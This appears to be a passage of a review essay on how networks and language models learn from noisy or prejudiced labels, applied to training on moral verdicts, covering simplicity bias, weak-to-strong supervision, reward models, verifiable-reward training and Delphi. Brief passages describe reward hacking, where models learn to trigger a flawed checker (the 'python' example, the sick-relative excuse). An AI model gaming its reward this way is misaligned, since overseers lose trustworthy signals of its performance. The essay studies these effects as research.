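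Inside the network, however, whales remained distinguishable from fish. When Bai and colleagues froze the other layers and retrained the last one with correct labels, accuracy rose to 81.7%, compared with 73.4% when the network had first been trained with symmetric noise. They used this separation in a method that trains the network for much longer than early stopping would allow, then groups the examples under each label by how the network represents them. The method assumes that the largest group has the right label and gives each smaller group the label of the class it lies closest to. In a comparison using another network, the method raised accuracy from 65.2% to 72.7% at 20% noise, and from 70.4% to 80.2% at 12%.

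Such a method might find a group of promises broken to foreigners among the cases labelled "acceptable". Except for the nationality of the person promised, these cases resemble the broken promises that annotators condemned, so the method would relabel them "wrong". But promises broken because of an emergency may resemble the condemned ones just as closely, and the method would then relabel those too. The similarity between two groups doesn't show whether the remaining difference justifies a different verdict.

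Bai and colleagues also found groups like this in real data. In a collection of a million photographs of clothes, for example, sleep T-shirts had the label "underwear". Pretraining the network on the images without labels did not solve the problem. The network then learned the correct labels faster, but it also learned the wrong ones faster, and the gap between the two narrowed.

### Errors that suit the network

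How easily a network learns an error also depends on its design. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2020) showed this in *How Does a Neural Network's Architecture Impact Its Robustness to Noisy Labels?* using altered CIFAR-10 images. They coloured one pixel pink near the corner of each image and defined the correct label as the position of that pixel. For the wrong labels, they used whatever the photograph showed, such as a cat.

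They trained two networks on these images. A convolutional network has a structure that suits recognising objects, while a fully connected network lacks that structure but needs fewer examples to learn the position of a pixel. When half the images had the wrong kind of label, the fully connected network labelled 90.5% of new images correctly and the convolutional one 68.1%. When 40% of the labels were swapped between classes instead, the two scored 87.5% and 84.8%. The convolutional network was therefore not much worse at the task in general, but it had trouble with errors that it was well equipped to learn.

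At higher error rates, the convolutional network no longer learned the true rule. Li and colleagues trained both networks on data with 75% errors of this kind, using DivideMix, a robust method that treats doubtful examples as unlabelled. They then used correct labels to train a simple classifier on each network's internal representations. It scored 100% on the fully connected network's representations and 15% on the convolutional network's. Retraining the last layer, which had recovered the whales, could therefore recover almost nothing here.

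Li and colleagues measure how well a network suits a rule by dividing both into parts and finding how many examples each part of the network needs to learn the corresponding part of the rule. The largest of these numbers is their measure of fit. They hypothesize that a network resists noise if its design suits the true rule better than it suits the errors, though they proved this only for a simplified case. The hypothesis gives a practical reason to care about Sterkenburg and colleagues' point that the length of a description depends on the language. How simple a moral rule is likewise depends on the network that has to learn it.

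In another of their experiments, the wrong labels depended on the connections between points in a diagram, and a network that received no information about the connections could not learn those errors. This suggests that engineers could prevent similar errors by deleting every mention of nationality from the accounts of broken promises. However, names and places would often reveal nationality anyway, and some justified exceptions depend on who the people are.

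### Every problem solved twice

Each picture in these experiments had a single label, but text often contains competing answers to the same question. Krestnikov trained language models on such text, using 5,000 mathematics problems that were each solved step by step, once correctly and once wrongly. The problems covered arithmetic, factoring, equation solving and differentiation.

In one version, the wrong solution contained a random slip, such as 6x + 15 − 4x = 2x + 11. In another, all the wrong solutions to a given type of problem followed one false rule, such as a(b + c) = ab + c. The models were trained on nothing else, so they had no other source of information about which solution was right. Right and wrong solutions were equally common and looked alike. The two versions differed in the content of the errors and in whether one rule produced them.

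Researchers usually score such a model by comparing the probabilities it gives to the correct solution and to one wrong solution. This comparison is misleading when an error can take several forms. Suppose a model has no preference, so it gives half its probability to the correct solution and half to wrong ones. If there are twelve possible slips, about the average number, and the model cannot predict which one the data contained, each gets 0.5/12, or about 4%. The model then appears to favor the correct solution by 50% to 4%.

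Krestnikov therefore counted all the wrong solutions that the error generator could have written:

share = P(correct) / [P(correct) + the sum of P(wrong) over all possible wrong solutions].

Copying the frequencies in the data then gives 50%, however many forms the errors take.

On this measure, models with 86 million parameters gave correct solutions 59.0% against random errors. When Krestnikov counted only the wrong solution that appeared in the data, the same models scored 77.6%, and they preferred the correct solution in 87.4% of pairs. The older measures thus made an advantage of 9 points above 50% look like one of 28 or 37.

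Smaller models showed no preference for the correct solutions, with shares from 18.6% at 3.5 million parameters to 44.1% at 26 million. These low scores don't show a preference for the errors in the data, because small models also spread probability over wrong solutions that never appeared in training. On related problems with no errors in the data, the smallest model gave the correct answer only 64% of the probability, while the largest gave it 99.7%. In a second dataset, which presented each problem with either a right or a wrong solution, models preferred correct solutions from 12 million parameters up, and the largest scored 59.4%.

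When the false solutions all followed one consistent rule, models chose the correct solution in 43.5% to 48.8% of pairs, depending on their size. The false solutions were slightly shorter on average, and shorter texts tend to get more probability. When both solutions were the same length, the largest models chose the correct one 49.3% of the time, so they had essentially no preference. Krestnikov also replaced names consistently in Wikipedia paragraphs, turning every "France" into "Japan" and every "Paris" into "Tokyo". Models again had essentially no preference, choosing the true paragraph in 46 to 49% of pairs.

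Results differed for one false rule, which added a fixed number to the first multiplication in a problem and left the rest of the working correct. Against this rule, correct solutions scored 55.6% at 86 million parameters and 62.6% at 3.5 million. Each problem had only one possible wrong solution, which was as long as the correct one, so neither known distortion explains the result. Krestnikov has no tested explanation. Models evidently filter out some consistent errors, but nobody yet knows which property of the rule determines whether they do.

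### When the model can predict the mistake

The revised version of Krestnikov's paper withdraws several claims from the first. The central evidence came from an experiment that replaced one false rule with two and chose between them at random for each problem. The models' success in pairs rose from 47% to 79%, but the share of probability on the correct solutions hardly changed, from 47.9% to 47.8%. The models had only divided the same amount of probability between two wrong solutions instead of giving it all to one. The higher success rate therefore doesn't show, as it first seemed to, that truth gains an advantage when a model has to remember which false rule applies where.

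Krestnikov also withdrew the claims that the preference for truth grows with the length of the false rule, that models of every size show this preference, and that consistent errors push the correct answer below chance. To test the claim about length, Krestnikov used a false rule that added one of a set of stored numbers to a product. In the largest models, the correct share was 51.9% with 4 stored numbers, 52.6% with 16 and 51.3% with 64.

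Predictability did make a difference. In a further experiment, each wrong product was off by one of ten fixed amounts, and the last digit of a number in the problem determined which. A model can learn this connection. In other versions the choice depended on more digits, on all the numbers together, or on chance. The results below come from models with 474 million parameters, tested on new problems:

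| What determined the wrong answer | Share of probability on the correct answer |
|---|---|
| Chance | 54.9% |
| All the numbers in the problem, in a way the models did not learn | 54.8% |
| Three digits | 48.8% |
| Two digits | 49.2% |
| One digit | 43.4% |

In models with up to 3 billion parameters, the share stayed at 53 to 57% for errors the models couldn't predict and at 43 to 45% for errors that depended on one digit.

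The correct answer still got 65% when compared only with the wrong answer that the digit pointed to, so the 43% figure doesn't show a preference for the error. Very roughly, the correct answer had 43% of the probability, the predictable wrong answer had a quarter, and the other wrong answers shared the remaining third. A model that was merely less confident in its arithmetic could produce the same figures. Krestnikov had kept only ratios of probabilities, which cannot distinguish lower confidence from a preference for the error. The versions also contained different problems, so one may have been harder to learn. The experiment shows that the correct answer loses its advantage when the mistake is predictable, but it is unclear whether the mistake gains an advantage.

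Consistent errors gain quickly when they outnumber correct answers in the data. When a false rule supplied 60% of the solutions, the smallest models rated the false solution likelier than the correct one on 72% of problems, and this rose to 90% when the rule supplied 80%. Comparing the two solutions is fair because each problem has only one wrong solution. The 72% and 90% are shares of problems, not the probabilities the models gave to false answers. A model that gave the false answer a 60% probability on every problem would rate it likelier every time, and would always output it if it took the likeliest answer.

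A majority of random errors has much less effect on models. When the training data contained four random errors for every correct solution, models with 86 million parameters still gave the correct solution 36% of the probability, more than its 20% share of the data. The difference is in the direction one would expect from the experiments on images with mostly random labels.

Krestnikov also tried making a false rule clash with other knowledge, by adding steps that check results using a different kind of mathematics. The smallest models then preferred the correct solution in 71% of pairs instead of 47%, and the largest in about 60% instead of 51%. This could matter for moral verdicts, since a prejudice often conflicts with principles that the same annotators apply elsewhere. But Krestnikov measured only preferences between paired solutions in this experiment, so some or all of the gain may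 again come from the measure itself.

The paper makes no claims about commercial models, which are far larger than the models tested and learn from much more than mathematics. The result for random errors may also depend on the model's design, because an older design with 413 million parameters scored only 51.2%. Krestnikov no longer claims to have shown that compression causes any of these results.

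These results should be applied to moral judgments with some care, since errors cannot scatter when there are only two verdicts. Verdicts with written reasons are more like the mathematics problems, because the reasons can vary. Ten inattentive annotators who excuse a broken promise may give ten unrelated reasons, while ten who share a prejudice may all give the same one. A model that learns from written reasons, such as those on the forum behind Scruples, could predict the second group's text much more easily.

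### Why a network may prefer the wrong rule

The false rules in Krestnikov's main experiments usually only tied with the true ones. A network can even learn a wrong rule instead of one that fits its labels better. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, illustrate this with photographs of white swans and bears. Colour separates most of them but fails on polar bears. Shape would separate nearly all of them but is harder to compute.

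Researchers measured a feature's simplicity by how many straight pieces a boundary needs to separate the classes using that feature. The simplest feature needs only one cut. In a more complex feature, the two classes alternate in bands, so a classifier has to cut between every pair of neighboring bands. The researchers then trained networks on data with both kinds of feature. To see which feature a network relied on, they shuffled one feature's values among the examples and checked whether the network's answers changed.

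In the most informative experiment, the simple feature predicted 95% of the labels and each complex feature predicted all of them. Six networks of different sizes relied only on the simple feature and reached 94 to 95% accuracy on new data. When Shah and colleagues removed the simple feature, the same networks learned the complex ones and made no errors, so they had enough capacity and data to learn them.

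The networks reached between 98% and nearly 100% accuracy on their training data, so they must have memorized most of the examples that the simple feature got wrong, even though the data contained features that explained all of them. Similarly, a model trained on moral judgments could learn that "breaking a promise is wrong" and memorize each justified exception without learning the principle behind them. It would agree with the annotators on the training cases, but in a new case it would condemn someone who broke a promise because they stopped to help an injured cyclist.

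Larger image networks behaved similarly. Shah and colleagues stacked a handwritten digit on top of a photograph, always a zero with a car and a one with a truck. Four standard networks used only the digit, although one could tell cars from trucks with 95% accuracy when it had only the photographs. In the synthetic tests, combining several networks did not help because they all had the same bias.

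These datasets exaggerate the problem by design. Few real features differ so sharply in simplicity, and Shah and colleagues only conjecture that their conclusions hold more widely. They did prove, for one small network and dataset, that training leads the network to rely on the simple feature. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) later defined the bias more rigorously and established it for networks with one hidden layer.

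The preference for a simple rule can also depend on how much data there is. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat a network as if it were looking for the shortest description of its labels. A rule then has an expected cost of

L + N × D,

where L is the number of bits needed to describe the rule, N is the number of examples, and D is the average number of extra bits per label that the rule costs because its predictions are imperfect. A complex rule that predicts better becomes the cheaper choice when

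N > (L_complex − L_simple) / (D_simple − D_complex).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that describing what counts as an emergency takes 1,000 bits, and that emergencies excuse 2% of broken promises. A model without this exception has to give every account a 2% chance of being "acceptable", which adds 0.14 bits per account to the encoding of the labels. Including the exception saves bits overall after about 7,100 accounts. If annotators excuse every promise broken to a foreigner, and such promises also make up 2% of the accounts, a 20-bit clause describes the whole pattern and saves bits overall after about 140 accounts.

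Marty and colleagues tested the theory on handwritten digits with a misleading colour and a small watermark. As the data grew, networks came to rely on different features, in the order the theory predicts. In Krestnikov's experiments, lengthening a false rule made no difference, which is a reason not to take the bit counts too literally. The two sets of results don't directly conflict, because Krestnikov's models were trained on both answers and could do best by learning both, while the features in Marty and colleagues' experiments competed to predict a single label.

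### Prejudices and justified exceptions

In the experiments by Shah and by Marty, the labels mostly followed the complex rule, so more data could help the model learn it instead of the simple one. When the labels are prejudiced, more data counts against the fair rule. If annotators excuse every promise broken to a foreigner, a model that treats foreigners fairly fits the labels worse than one that doesn't, and each new account labelled by the same annotators widens the gap. The prejudiced rule is also simpler, so both simplicity and fit favour it.

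More data can also teach a model subtler prejudices. Marty and colleagues point out that a network with enough data will pick up complex cues about where an example comes from if they improve its predictions, and that limiting the data can prevent this. In moral accounts, such a cue might be a writing style that annotators associate with educated people. The data needed to learn a complicated emergency rule may be enough to learn that cue too.

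A preference for simplicity can create a bias that the annotators don't have. Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2018), in *Simplicity Creates Inequity*, showed in a formal model that simple prediction rules turn a group's disadvantage into bias against that group. Suppose fair annotators excuse a broken promise exactly when the person had a good reason, and that 60% of the locals in the accounts had one, compared with 40% of the foreigners. A model too simple to recognise good reasons can still improve its predictions by using nationality. It will then judge foreigners more harshly, including those who had good reasons. If it always gives the more likely answer, it will excuse every local and no foreigner. The paper connects this result to the psychology of stereotypes, since the result applies to any process that produces simple models.

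*Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) argues that the bias can also harm a group when the data are balanced and have no obvious shortcut, if that group's examples are more complex for the model. For example, if a dataset contained equal numbers of accounts from a community with elaborate duties between cousins and a community with few such duties, a model could still learn the second community's verdicts well but treat many of the first community's as exceptions.

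Some justified exceptions are simple. "A promise made at gunpoint does not bind" is a short rule, and the cases it covers are easy to recognise. Prejudices can be complex, especially when they vary from one annotator to the next. One person may be harsh on the rich and another on the young. Such prejudices partly cancel in a majority vote, and they look much like noise to a network that isn't given the annotators' identities. Recruiting annotators from different backgrounds should therefore make their prejudices easier to remove through training, while recruiting more people from the same background mainly adds examples of the prejudice they share.

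## Fine-tuning pretrained models on flawed verdicts

Most of the networks discussed so far started with random parameters and learned everything from their training labels. Developers now usually start with a language model pretrained on a vast amount of text and fine-tune it on a much smaller set of verdicts. The pretraining text includes many arguments about promises, excuses and emergencies, so the model may already have a feature that connects breaking a promise to a friend with dodging a train fare. A network trained from scratch might never learn that feature.

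Fine-tuning then requires less information from the verdicts. Suppose the model already represents a thousand candidate rules about promises, and the labels are needed only to select one. Selecting it takes log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits. If 20% of the labels are random errors, each label supplies at most 1 − 0.72 = 0.28 bits, so in the ideal case about 36 well-chosen verdicts would be enough. The earlier example assumed 1,000 bits just to describe what counts as an emergency to a network that lacked the concept.

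The thousand candidates probably also include "wrong unless the person let down was a foreigner", since people have written down their prejudices too. Fine-tuning on labels that follow this rule would select it just as quickly.

### Weak teachers and strong students

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov et al., 2023) tests the idea that labels can select a concept instead of teaching it. Burns and colleagues wanted to know whether people could supervise models more capable than themselves. They reasoned that a model able to write complicated code should also have some idea whether the code does what the user asked. A supervisor would then only need to elicit that knowledge, and flawed labels might be enough. Rather than wait for such models, they replaced the human supervisor with a weaker model.

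They fine-tuned a small pretrained model on correct labels and had it label new examples, mistakes included. They then fine-tuned a larger pretrained model, the student, on those labels. For comparison, they also trained the larger model on correct labels. Their measure of success is the performance gap recovered:

(student's accuracy − weak teacher's accuracy) / (accuracy with correct labels − weak teacher's accuracy).

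If the teacher scores 60%, the student 70% and the model trained on correct labels 80%, the student has recovered half the gap between the teacher and that model. A student that copied its teacher perfectly would also score 60% and recover none of the gap.

The students almost always outperformed their teachers, but the margin depended on the task. On 22 language datasets, some of them about ethics, they recovered more than 20% of the gap even with very weak teachers, and the largest students often recovered over 50%. On chess puzzles, they recovered almost none of it with the weakest teachers, but could recover more than 40% when teacher and student were closer in size. On the third task, predicting which of several responses people had preferred in the data behind ChatGPT, they usually recovered about 10% and almost never more than 20%. This result is the least encouraging for moral verdicts,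 which are more like preferences than chess moves. Burns and colleagues could not explain why the tasks differed.

The students also learned some of their teachers' mistakes. They agreed with their teachers more often than the teachers were right, so they must have made some of the same errors. This is weak evidence of copying, because both models could fail independently on the same hard questions. Accuracy during training provides stronger evidence. When the student was much larger than the teacher, its accuracy on the true labels often rose at first and then fell well before it had seen all the data once. It could not have memorized labels it had not yet seen, so it must have been learning to predict the teacher's errors. With unlimited data, a student trained this way should end up imitating its teacher perfectly.

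On the language datasets, stopping training at the best moment raised the share of the gap recovered by 15 percentage points compared with training to the end, and by 10 points compared with stopping when accuracy on the weak labels was highest. However, finding that moment required correct labels.

Larger students copied fewer of their teachers' errors than smaller ones did, even though they had more capacity to fit those errors. In initial experiments with artificial errors, students outperformed their teachers by more when the errors were harder to imitate. Both findings are discouraging for anyone relying on this effect to remove a prejudice, because a language model can probably imitate a prejudice very easily.

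Burns and colleagues reduced the copying by adding a loss term that rewards the student for confidence in its own predictions, even where they contradict the label. With the weakest teacher and the largest student, this raised the median share recovered on the language datasets from about 25% to nearly 80%. The student's agreement with wrong labels fell, while its agreement with correct labels changed less. The method did slightly worse than ordinary training for small students, and no method worked in every setting. The added term resembles early-learning regularization, except that the answers it preserves can come from pretraining as well as from early fine-tuning.

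Fine-tuning on flawed labels can also make a concept easier to read from the student's activations. On a subset of the language datasets, a simple classifier trained with correct labels on the original model's activations reached 72% accuracy. After the model was fine-tuned on the weak labels, the same kind of classifier reached 78%, compared with 82% for fine-tuning the whole model on correct labels. The student's own answers were noticeably less accurate than 78%, so its activations contained information about the correct answers that its outputs didn't reflect. Extracting that information required correct labels, as it did for the whales labelled as fish.

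### Knowledge the two models do not share

Elicitation may not be the whole explanation. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) suggests that the student also gains from knowledge that only the teacher has. A teacher and a student that are each right 70% of the time may fail on quite different questions, so each could correct some of the other's mistakes.

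Goel and colleagues measured the similarity of two models by how much more often their answers agree than their accuracies would produce by chance. The measure also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and uses the models' probabilities. They repeated the weak-to-strong experiment with 12 pairs of openly available models on 15 of the language tasks, using the loss that rewards confidence. Students gained more on tasks where they differed more from their teachers. The correlation between similarity and gain was −0.85, but it shrank to −0.35 when they controlled for the difference in accuracy between teacher and student. Much of the stronger correlation therefore reflects teachers that were better at the task than the student was before training.

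To separate the two explanations, Goel and colleagues divided the test questions according to whether the teacher was right and whether the student would have been right after training on correct labels. Where only the teacher was wrong, the student trained on the teacher's labels answered 71.9% correctly, which must have come from what it already knew. Where only the teacher was right, it answered 42.2% correctly, which they attribute to knowledge passed on by the teacher. Some of the 42.2% could be luck, since two training runs of the same model will differ on close calls, and a question with two possible answers is easy to get right by chance. Goel and colleagues say they have shown only a correlation.

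In a separate comparison of 130 language models, more capable models made more similar mistakes. If the trend continues, training one model on another's outputs will help less, and models will more often miss each other's mistakes.

Later theoretical work supports the view that a teacher's accuracy does not determine how good its student will be. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) gives an example in which the teachers' average squared error is 5 in two situations, yet the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other. The student does worse when the teachers' largest errors lie in a direction it can represent, because it cannot copy errors it has no way to express. Pretraining makes this protection less likely for moral verdicts because it lets the model represent most human biases.

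Oliveira and Paquette (2026), in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, study a favourable case. In simple two-layer networks with a particular kind of target, the student's error scales as the square of the teacher's, so cutting the teacher's error tenfold cuts the student's about a hundredfold. They also identify conditions under which the student does not improve at all. Other explanations for the gain are the student's greater capacity, stronger regularization or early stopping. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) removes all three by giving teacher and student the same class of models and training the student to convergence, and examines how the number of examples the teacher labels affects the result. *Trust Functions* (2026) reports that in practice students have still done worse than models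 trained on correct labels, and proposes learning when to trust the teacher.

### Random and flagged labels in reward models

Developers often use human comparisons to train a reward model, a network that scores a language model's responses, and then train the language model to score well. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, tested what random labels do to one. They started from a pretrained model with 8 billion parameters and used comparisons on a seven-point scale, from "significantly worse" to "significantly better". They replaced between 25% and 100% of the labels with random points on the scale and tested the results on two public benchmarks:

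| Labels replaced | Accuracy on RewardBench | Accuracy on RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.3% | 65.4% |
| 25% | 80.4% | 65.5% |
| 50% | 75.7% | 62.9% |
| 75% | 72.2% | 59.7% |
| 100% | 53.2% | 45.2% |

The model still performed well, partly because the noise was milder than the percentages suggest. A random point on the scale favours the wrong response only three times in seven. When half the labels are random, about 21% of the comparisons with a clear preference favour the wrong response and 71% still favour the right one. When three quarters are random, the figures are 32% and 57%. Rolnick and colleagues' image networks coped with a far smaller margin of correct labels over incorrect ones.

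Afsharrad and colleagues also tested what they call systematic noise, moving labels by one point on the scale. Accuracy on RewardBench stayed between 80.8% and 84.6%, even when they moved every label. But they chose the direction of each move at random, so the model had no consistent shift to learn. A one-point move can also turn a slight preference into a tie but never reverse it. The test therefore provides little evidence about bias. Moving 75% of the labels gave a lower score than moving all of them, which gives a sense of how much the scores vary for other reasons. The four-point fall on RewardBench with 25% random labels may be partly due to such variation.

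Nobody knows how many labels in the public datasets are wrong. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang et al., 2026) estimates the numbers with Cleanlab, a program that flags labels to which a trained model gives a low probability. It flagged 39% of the labels in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of human preferences, and 48% in SHP, which infers preferences from Reddit votes. In three other datasets it flagged between 1.4% and 6.1%.

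These figures are not error rates, because a model that has learned the majority view cannot distinguish sincere dissent from a slip. Pan and colleagues list subjective standards alongside fatigue among the causes of inconsistent labels. If 48% of SHP's two-valued labels were wrong at random, correct labels would lead by only four percentage points, and the dataset would be nearly worthless. A simpler explanation is that readers' votes are hard to predict from the text. The method may add to the difficulty, because Pan and colleagues model the score of each response separately. A response that beat a terrible alternative can be worse than one that lost to an excellent one, even though neither label is a mistake.

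A low share of flagged labels doesn't prove that the labels are good either. Another language model labelled UltraFeedback, and Cleanlab flagged only 6.1% of those labels. A single model with a consistent bias produces predictable labels, and a program that looks for unpredictable ones won't flag them.

This affects what happens to the data next. Pan and colleagues propose a training method that leaves out the examples whose labels clash most with those of similar responses, and they set the share to leave out equal to Cleanlab's estimate. It beat the other methods they tested at predicting the original labels after they had flipped some of them. Applied to SHP, the same rule would discard nearly half the preferences. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that the method could fail if the noise looks like a systematic pattern. (The robust losses for preference data described earlier keep every comparison.)

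### Wrong answers in reinforcement learning

Fine-tuning on labels shows the model an answer and makes that answer more likely. In reinforcement learning the model writes its own answers, and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. For mathematics, a program usually gives a reward of 1 if the final answer matches an answer key and 0 if it doesn't. In a popular method called GRPO, the model makes several attempts at each problem, and each attempt receives the weight

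(its reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards.

If four of sixteen attempts match the key, those four get a weight of about +1.7 and the others about −0.6. If none match, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

An error in the answer key therefore matters only if the model sometimes gives that wrong answer. In *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) call such labels active and wrong labels that the model never produces inactive. Under cross-entropy, by contrast, a wrong label produces the largest gradient when the model assigns it the lowest probability.

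This kind of training is closely related to noise-robust losses. If p is the probability that the model gives the answer in the key, the average reward is p, and maximizing it is the same as minimizing the absolute error. Dividing by the standard deviation changes the strength of the update toward that answer from p(1 − p) to √(p(1 − p)), which discounts improbable answers less. At p = 0.01 the strength is about 0.1, compared with 0.01 for absolute error and 0.99 for cross-entropy. The training should therefore resist errors in the key to which the model assigns low probability, but be vulnerable to those it considers likely.

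Several experiments had made reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards look very robust to wrong labels. Shao and colleagues reported that a model trained only on wrong answers came within 5% of one trained on correct answers on MATH-500, a standard set of maths problems. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, checked the data and found that at least 16% of the supposedly wrong answers were right. Some problems had several valid answers, and sometimes the checking program had failed to recognise a correct answer written in a different form.

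Zhu and Kang removed those problems and trained a model with 7 billion parameters on the remaining 12,769. Its accuracy was 8.5 to 10 points lower than when trained on correct answers, depending on the benchmark, and no better than that of a model rewarded only for putting its answer in a box. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers grew, and Zhu and Kang found no level that was harmless.

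When half the answers were wrong, none of five proposed improvements to GRPO consistently beat plain GRPO, including one that corrects for known error rates and was given the true rates. All five scored 3.1 to 7.3 points below plain GRPO with clean data.

The same model had produced the wrong answers in this experiment, so they were unusually easy to learn. During training, the model received 149% more reward on the wrong answers than another copy did on the correct ones. Zhu and Kang describe this as a confirmation bias loop, in which training entrenches mistakes that the model already tended to make. They also studied human mistakes in a dataset of questions and matching database queries, where 372 of 600 examples needed correction. Five models were 5.7 to 12.1 points more accurate when trained on the corrected version than on the original.

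When they used random whole numbers as the answer key, the model ended up worse than before training. This is harder to explain, because the model should rarely have matched the key. A lucky match may do disproportionate harm, because a single success among sixteen attempts gets a weight of about 3.9.

Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of faulty rewards and concluded that the structure of the errors matters more than their rate. Random errors mostly slow learning down. If the checker accepts wrong answers at a rate a and rejects right ones at a rate b, independently of what the answers say, the useful signal shrinks by the factor

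J = 1 − a − b.

*Rate or Fate?* (2026) predicts that the model learns the right answers if J is positive, drifts if J is zero, and learns the wrong answers if J is negative, and it finds the predicted boundary in programming tasks. With equal error rates, the boundary is at 50%, as it is for symmetric noise with two labels. Real models can fail at lower error rates. In a study by Lv and colleagues that Gupta and Joshi cite, one model tolerated flipped rewards on 40% of the questions, while another collapsed at 30%.

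Errors do far more damage when the model can learn to trigger them. In one experiment in the review, the checker wrongly accepted any answer containing the word "python", and the model's accuracy fell from 85.6% to 0.6%. Similarly, if a judge of moral questions approved any excuse that mentioned a sick relative, the model would soon mention one every time.

Yang and colleagues report a partial remedy. They found that early in training, the model's accuracy improves about equally on problems with right and wrong keys, because what it learns from the problems with right keys carries over to the others. Their method tracks the most common answer among the model's attempts at each problem. If that answer is becoming more common and has also been the most frequent so far in training, it replaces the key.

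They tested this on a model with 4 billion parameters, after replacing half of 800 keys with wrong answers that the model itself produced. The average score on six mathematics benchmarks rose from 35.5% to 41.9%. With wrong keys that the model was unlikely to produce, it rose from 36.1% to 44.9%. With the small-loss trick, the model scored only 18.1% in the first test, below its score of 24.8% before any training. In this kind of learning, a low loss often means that all the attempts were right or all were wrong, so the trick keeps the examples from which the model learns least.

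The supporting theorem assumes that the correct answer starts out more likely than the wrong one in the key. The method amounts to a majority vote among the model's own attempts, so if most of them share a mistake, that mistake will end up in the key. When 90% of the keys were wrong answers the model itself had produced, the method raised the score only from 21.7% to 25.1%, about where the model had started. Zhu and Kang did not test the method on their data.

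### Where moral verdicts differ

All these experiments measure success against answers that the researchers treat as correct. Without such answers, nobody could have calculated the share of the gap recovered, or shown that a student was right where it disagreed with its teacher. A model fine-tuned on moral verdicts may also disagree with its annotators in many cases, but whether it has corrected them is a moral question.

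Burns and colleagues give two further reasons for caution. Their student models were not especially good at imitating small language models, whereas a model trained on human text is likely to be very good at predicting what people will say, including their mistakes. The students' pretraining text may also have included many of the tasks, written by people who could do them well. Such text is a fairly reliable guide to mathematics or grammar, but on a disputed moral question it contains conflicting answers.

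A pretrained model's errors are also not independent of the annotators' errors, because people wrote the text it learned from. As with a majority vote, agreement between the two is reassuring only if their errors are independent. If each is wrong on 20% of cases with two possible verdicts, independent errors would leave them wrong on only about 6% of the cases where they agree. If both are wrong on the same cases, the figure stays at 20%. A loss that rewards the model's confidence in its own predictions would then only reinforce the shared errors.

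The pretraining text and the annotators can also disagree when neither is wrong. Annotators from a community where cousins have many duties to each other might condemn someone for missing a cousin's wedding. If most of the pretraining text treats such absences as trivial, the same loss would push the model to judge them trivial too, despite the annotators' labels.

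## What a model trained on conflicting moral verdicts learns

Without agreed answers to moral questions, researchers can test a model trained on moral verdicts mostly for whether it agrees with people and is consistent. The best-known such model is Delphi, which the Allen Institute for AI put online in October 2021.

### How Delphi learned its verdicts

In *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021) built Delphi by fine-tuning a pretrained language model with 11 billion parameters on 1.7 million moral judgments. Given a short description of an act, Delphi classifies it as positive, neutral or negative and adds a phrase such as "it's rude".

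The judgments came from five existing datasets. In the largest, Social Chemistry, paid workers wrote rules of thumb about everyday situations taken from Reddit, an advice column and short stories. ETHICS supplied short scenarios labelled right or wrong. For Moral Stories, workers wrote one action that follows a given norm and one that breaks it. The Social Bias Inference Corpus contains online posts that workers rated for offensiveness, and Scruples supplied comparisons between two actions.

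Jiang and colleagues left the workers' judgments unchanged but put them in a common format. For example, they labeled both posting something offensive and breaking the norm in a moral story as "bad." They also multiplied the examples by turning statements into questions, adding background, and negating rules so that Delphi would learn to reject the false version. Judging by the totals, the 1.7 million examples come from roughly 320,000 separate judgments. One careless judgment in Social Chemistry could therefore appear in six consistent examples, which makes it easier to learn than an error that appears once.

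The data also contained fewer contradictions than moral opinion does. ETHICS left out divisive cases, and in Moral Stories the writing task determined each label, so no one had a chance to disagree.

Training ran for about four passes over the data, with early stopping based on a validation set. Because that set came from the same sources as the training data, early stopping would not have kept out biases that the workers shared.

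Delphi's best-known accuracy figure is 92.8%, the average of two tests in which three people rated whether each answer was plausible and the majority decided. Jiang and colleagues contrast it with 60.2% for GPT-3, a language model from 2020, but they calculated that score by automatically comparing GPT-3's answers with the labels. When GPT-3 was given thirty examples first and people rated its answers, it scored 82.8%. On descriptions of acts, Delphi matched the labels 80.4% of the time with three categories, and 93.5% when positive and neutral counted as one. Always choosing the most common category would score 40.6% and 66.1%, respectively.

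None of these scores can show that Delphi corrected its teachers, because any answer that improved on theirs would usually count as an error.

Delphi did learn many exceptions. It judged ignoring a friend's phone call "rude" but acceptable after a fight with the friend. Jiang and colleagues tested Delphi on 259 acts whose context they had varied by hand, and it was right on 88.7%. In another experiment, they trained a smaller model on a random 1% of the data, which included acts with added context. It did better than one trained on the 7% of examples that described acts without context. The model apparently learned more from examples of exceptions than it would have from a larger number of plain rules.

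### Contradictions the annotators did not supply

Jiang and colleagues also found inconsistencies in the model's verdicts. Practising the drums was "okay" at 12:00 and 12:15 but "rude" at 12:30. Torturing a cat in secret was "cruel", but doing it "if others don't see it" was "okay". Genocide was "wrong", but "okay" if it created jobs.

Few annotators probably held these views. The verdicts on drumming look like the high-frequency errors described earlier, where a network's output changes between nearly identical inputs. Jiang and colleagues give a more systematic cause for the verdict on genocide. Phrases like "creates jobs" usually accompany good acts, so they can push a verdict towards approval whatever the act is. A simple feature then overrides a more complex one, as in Shah and colleagues' experiments. So a model can be less consistent than its annotators in some respects, even if training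 removes many of their slips.

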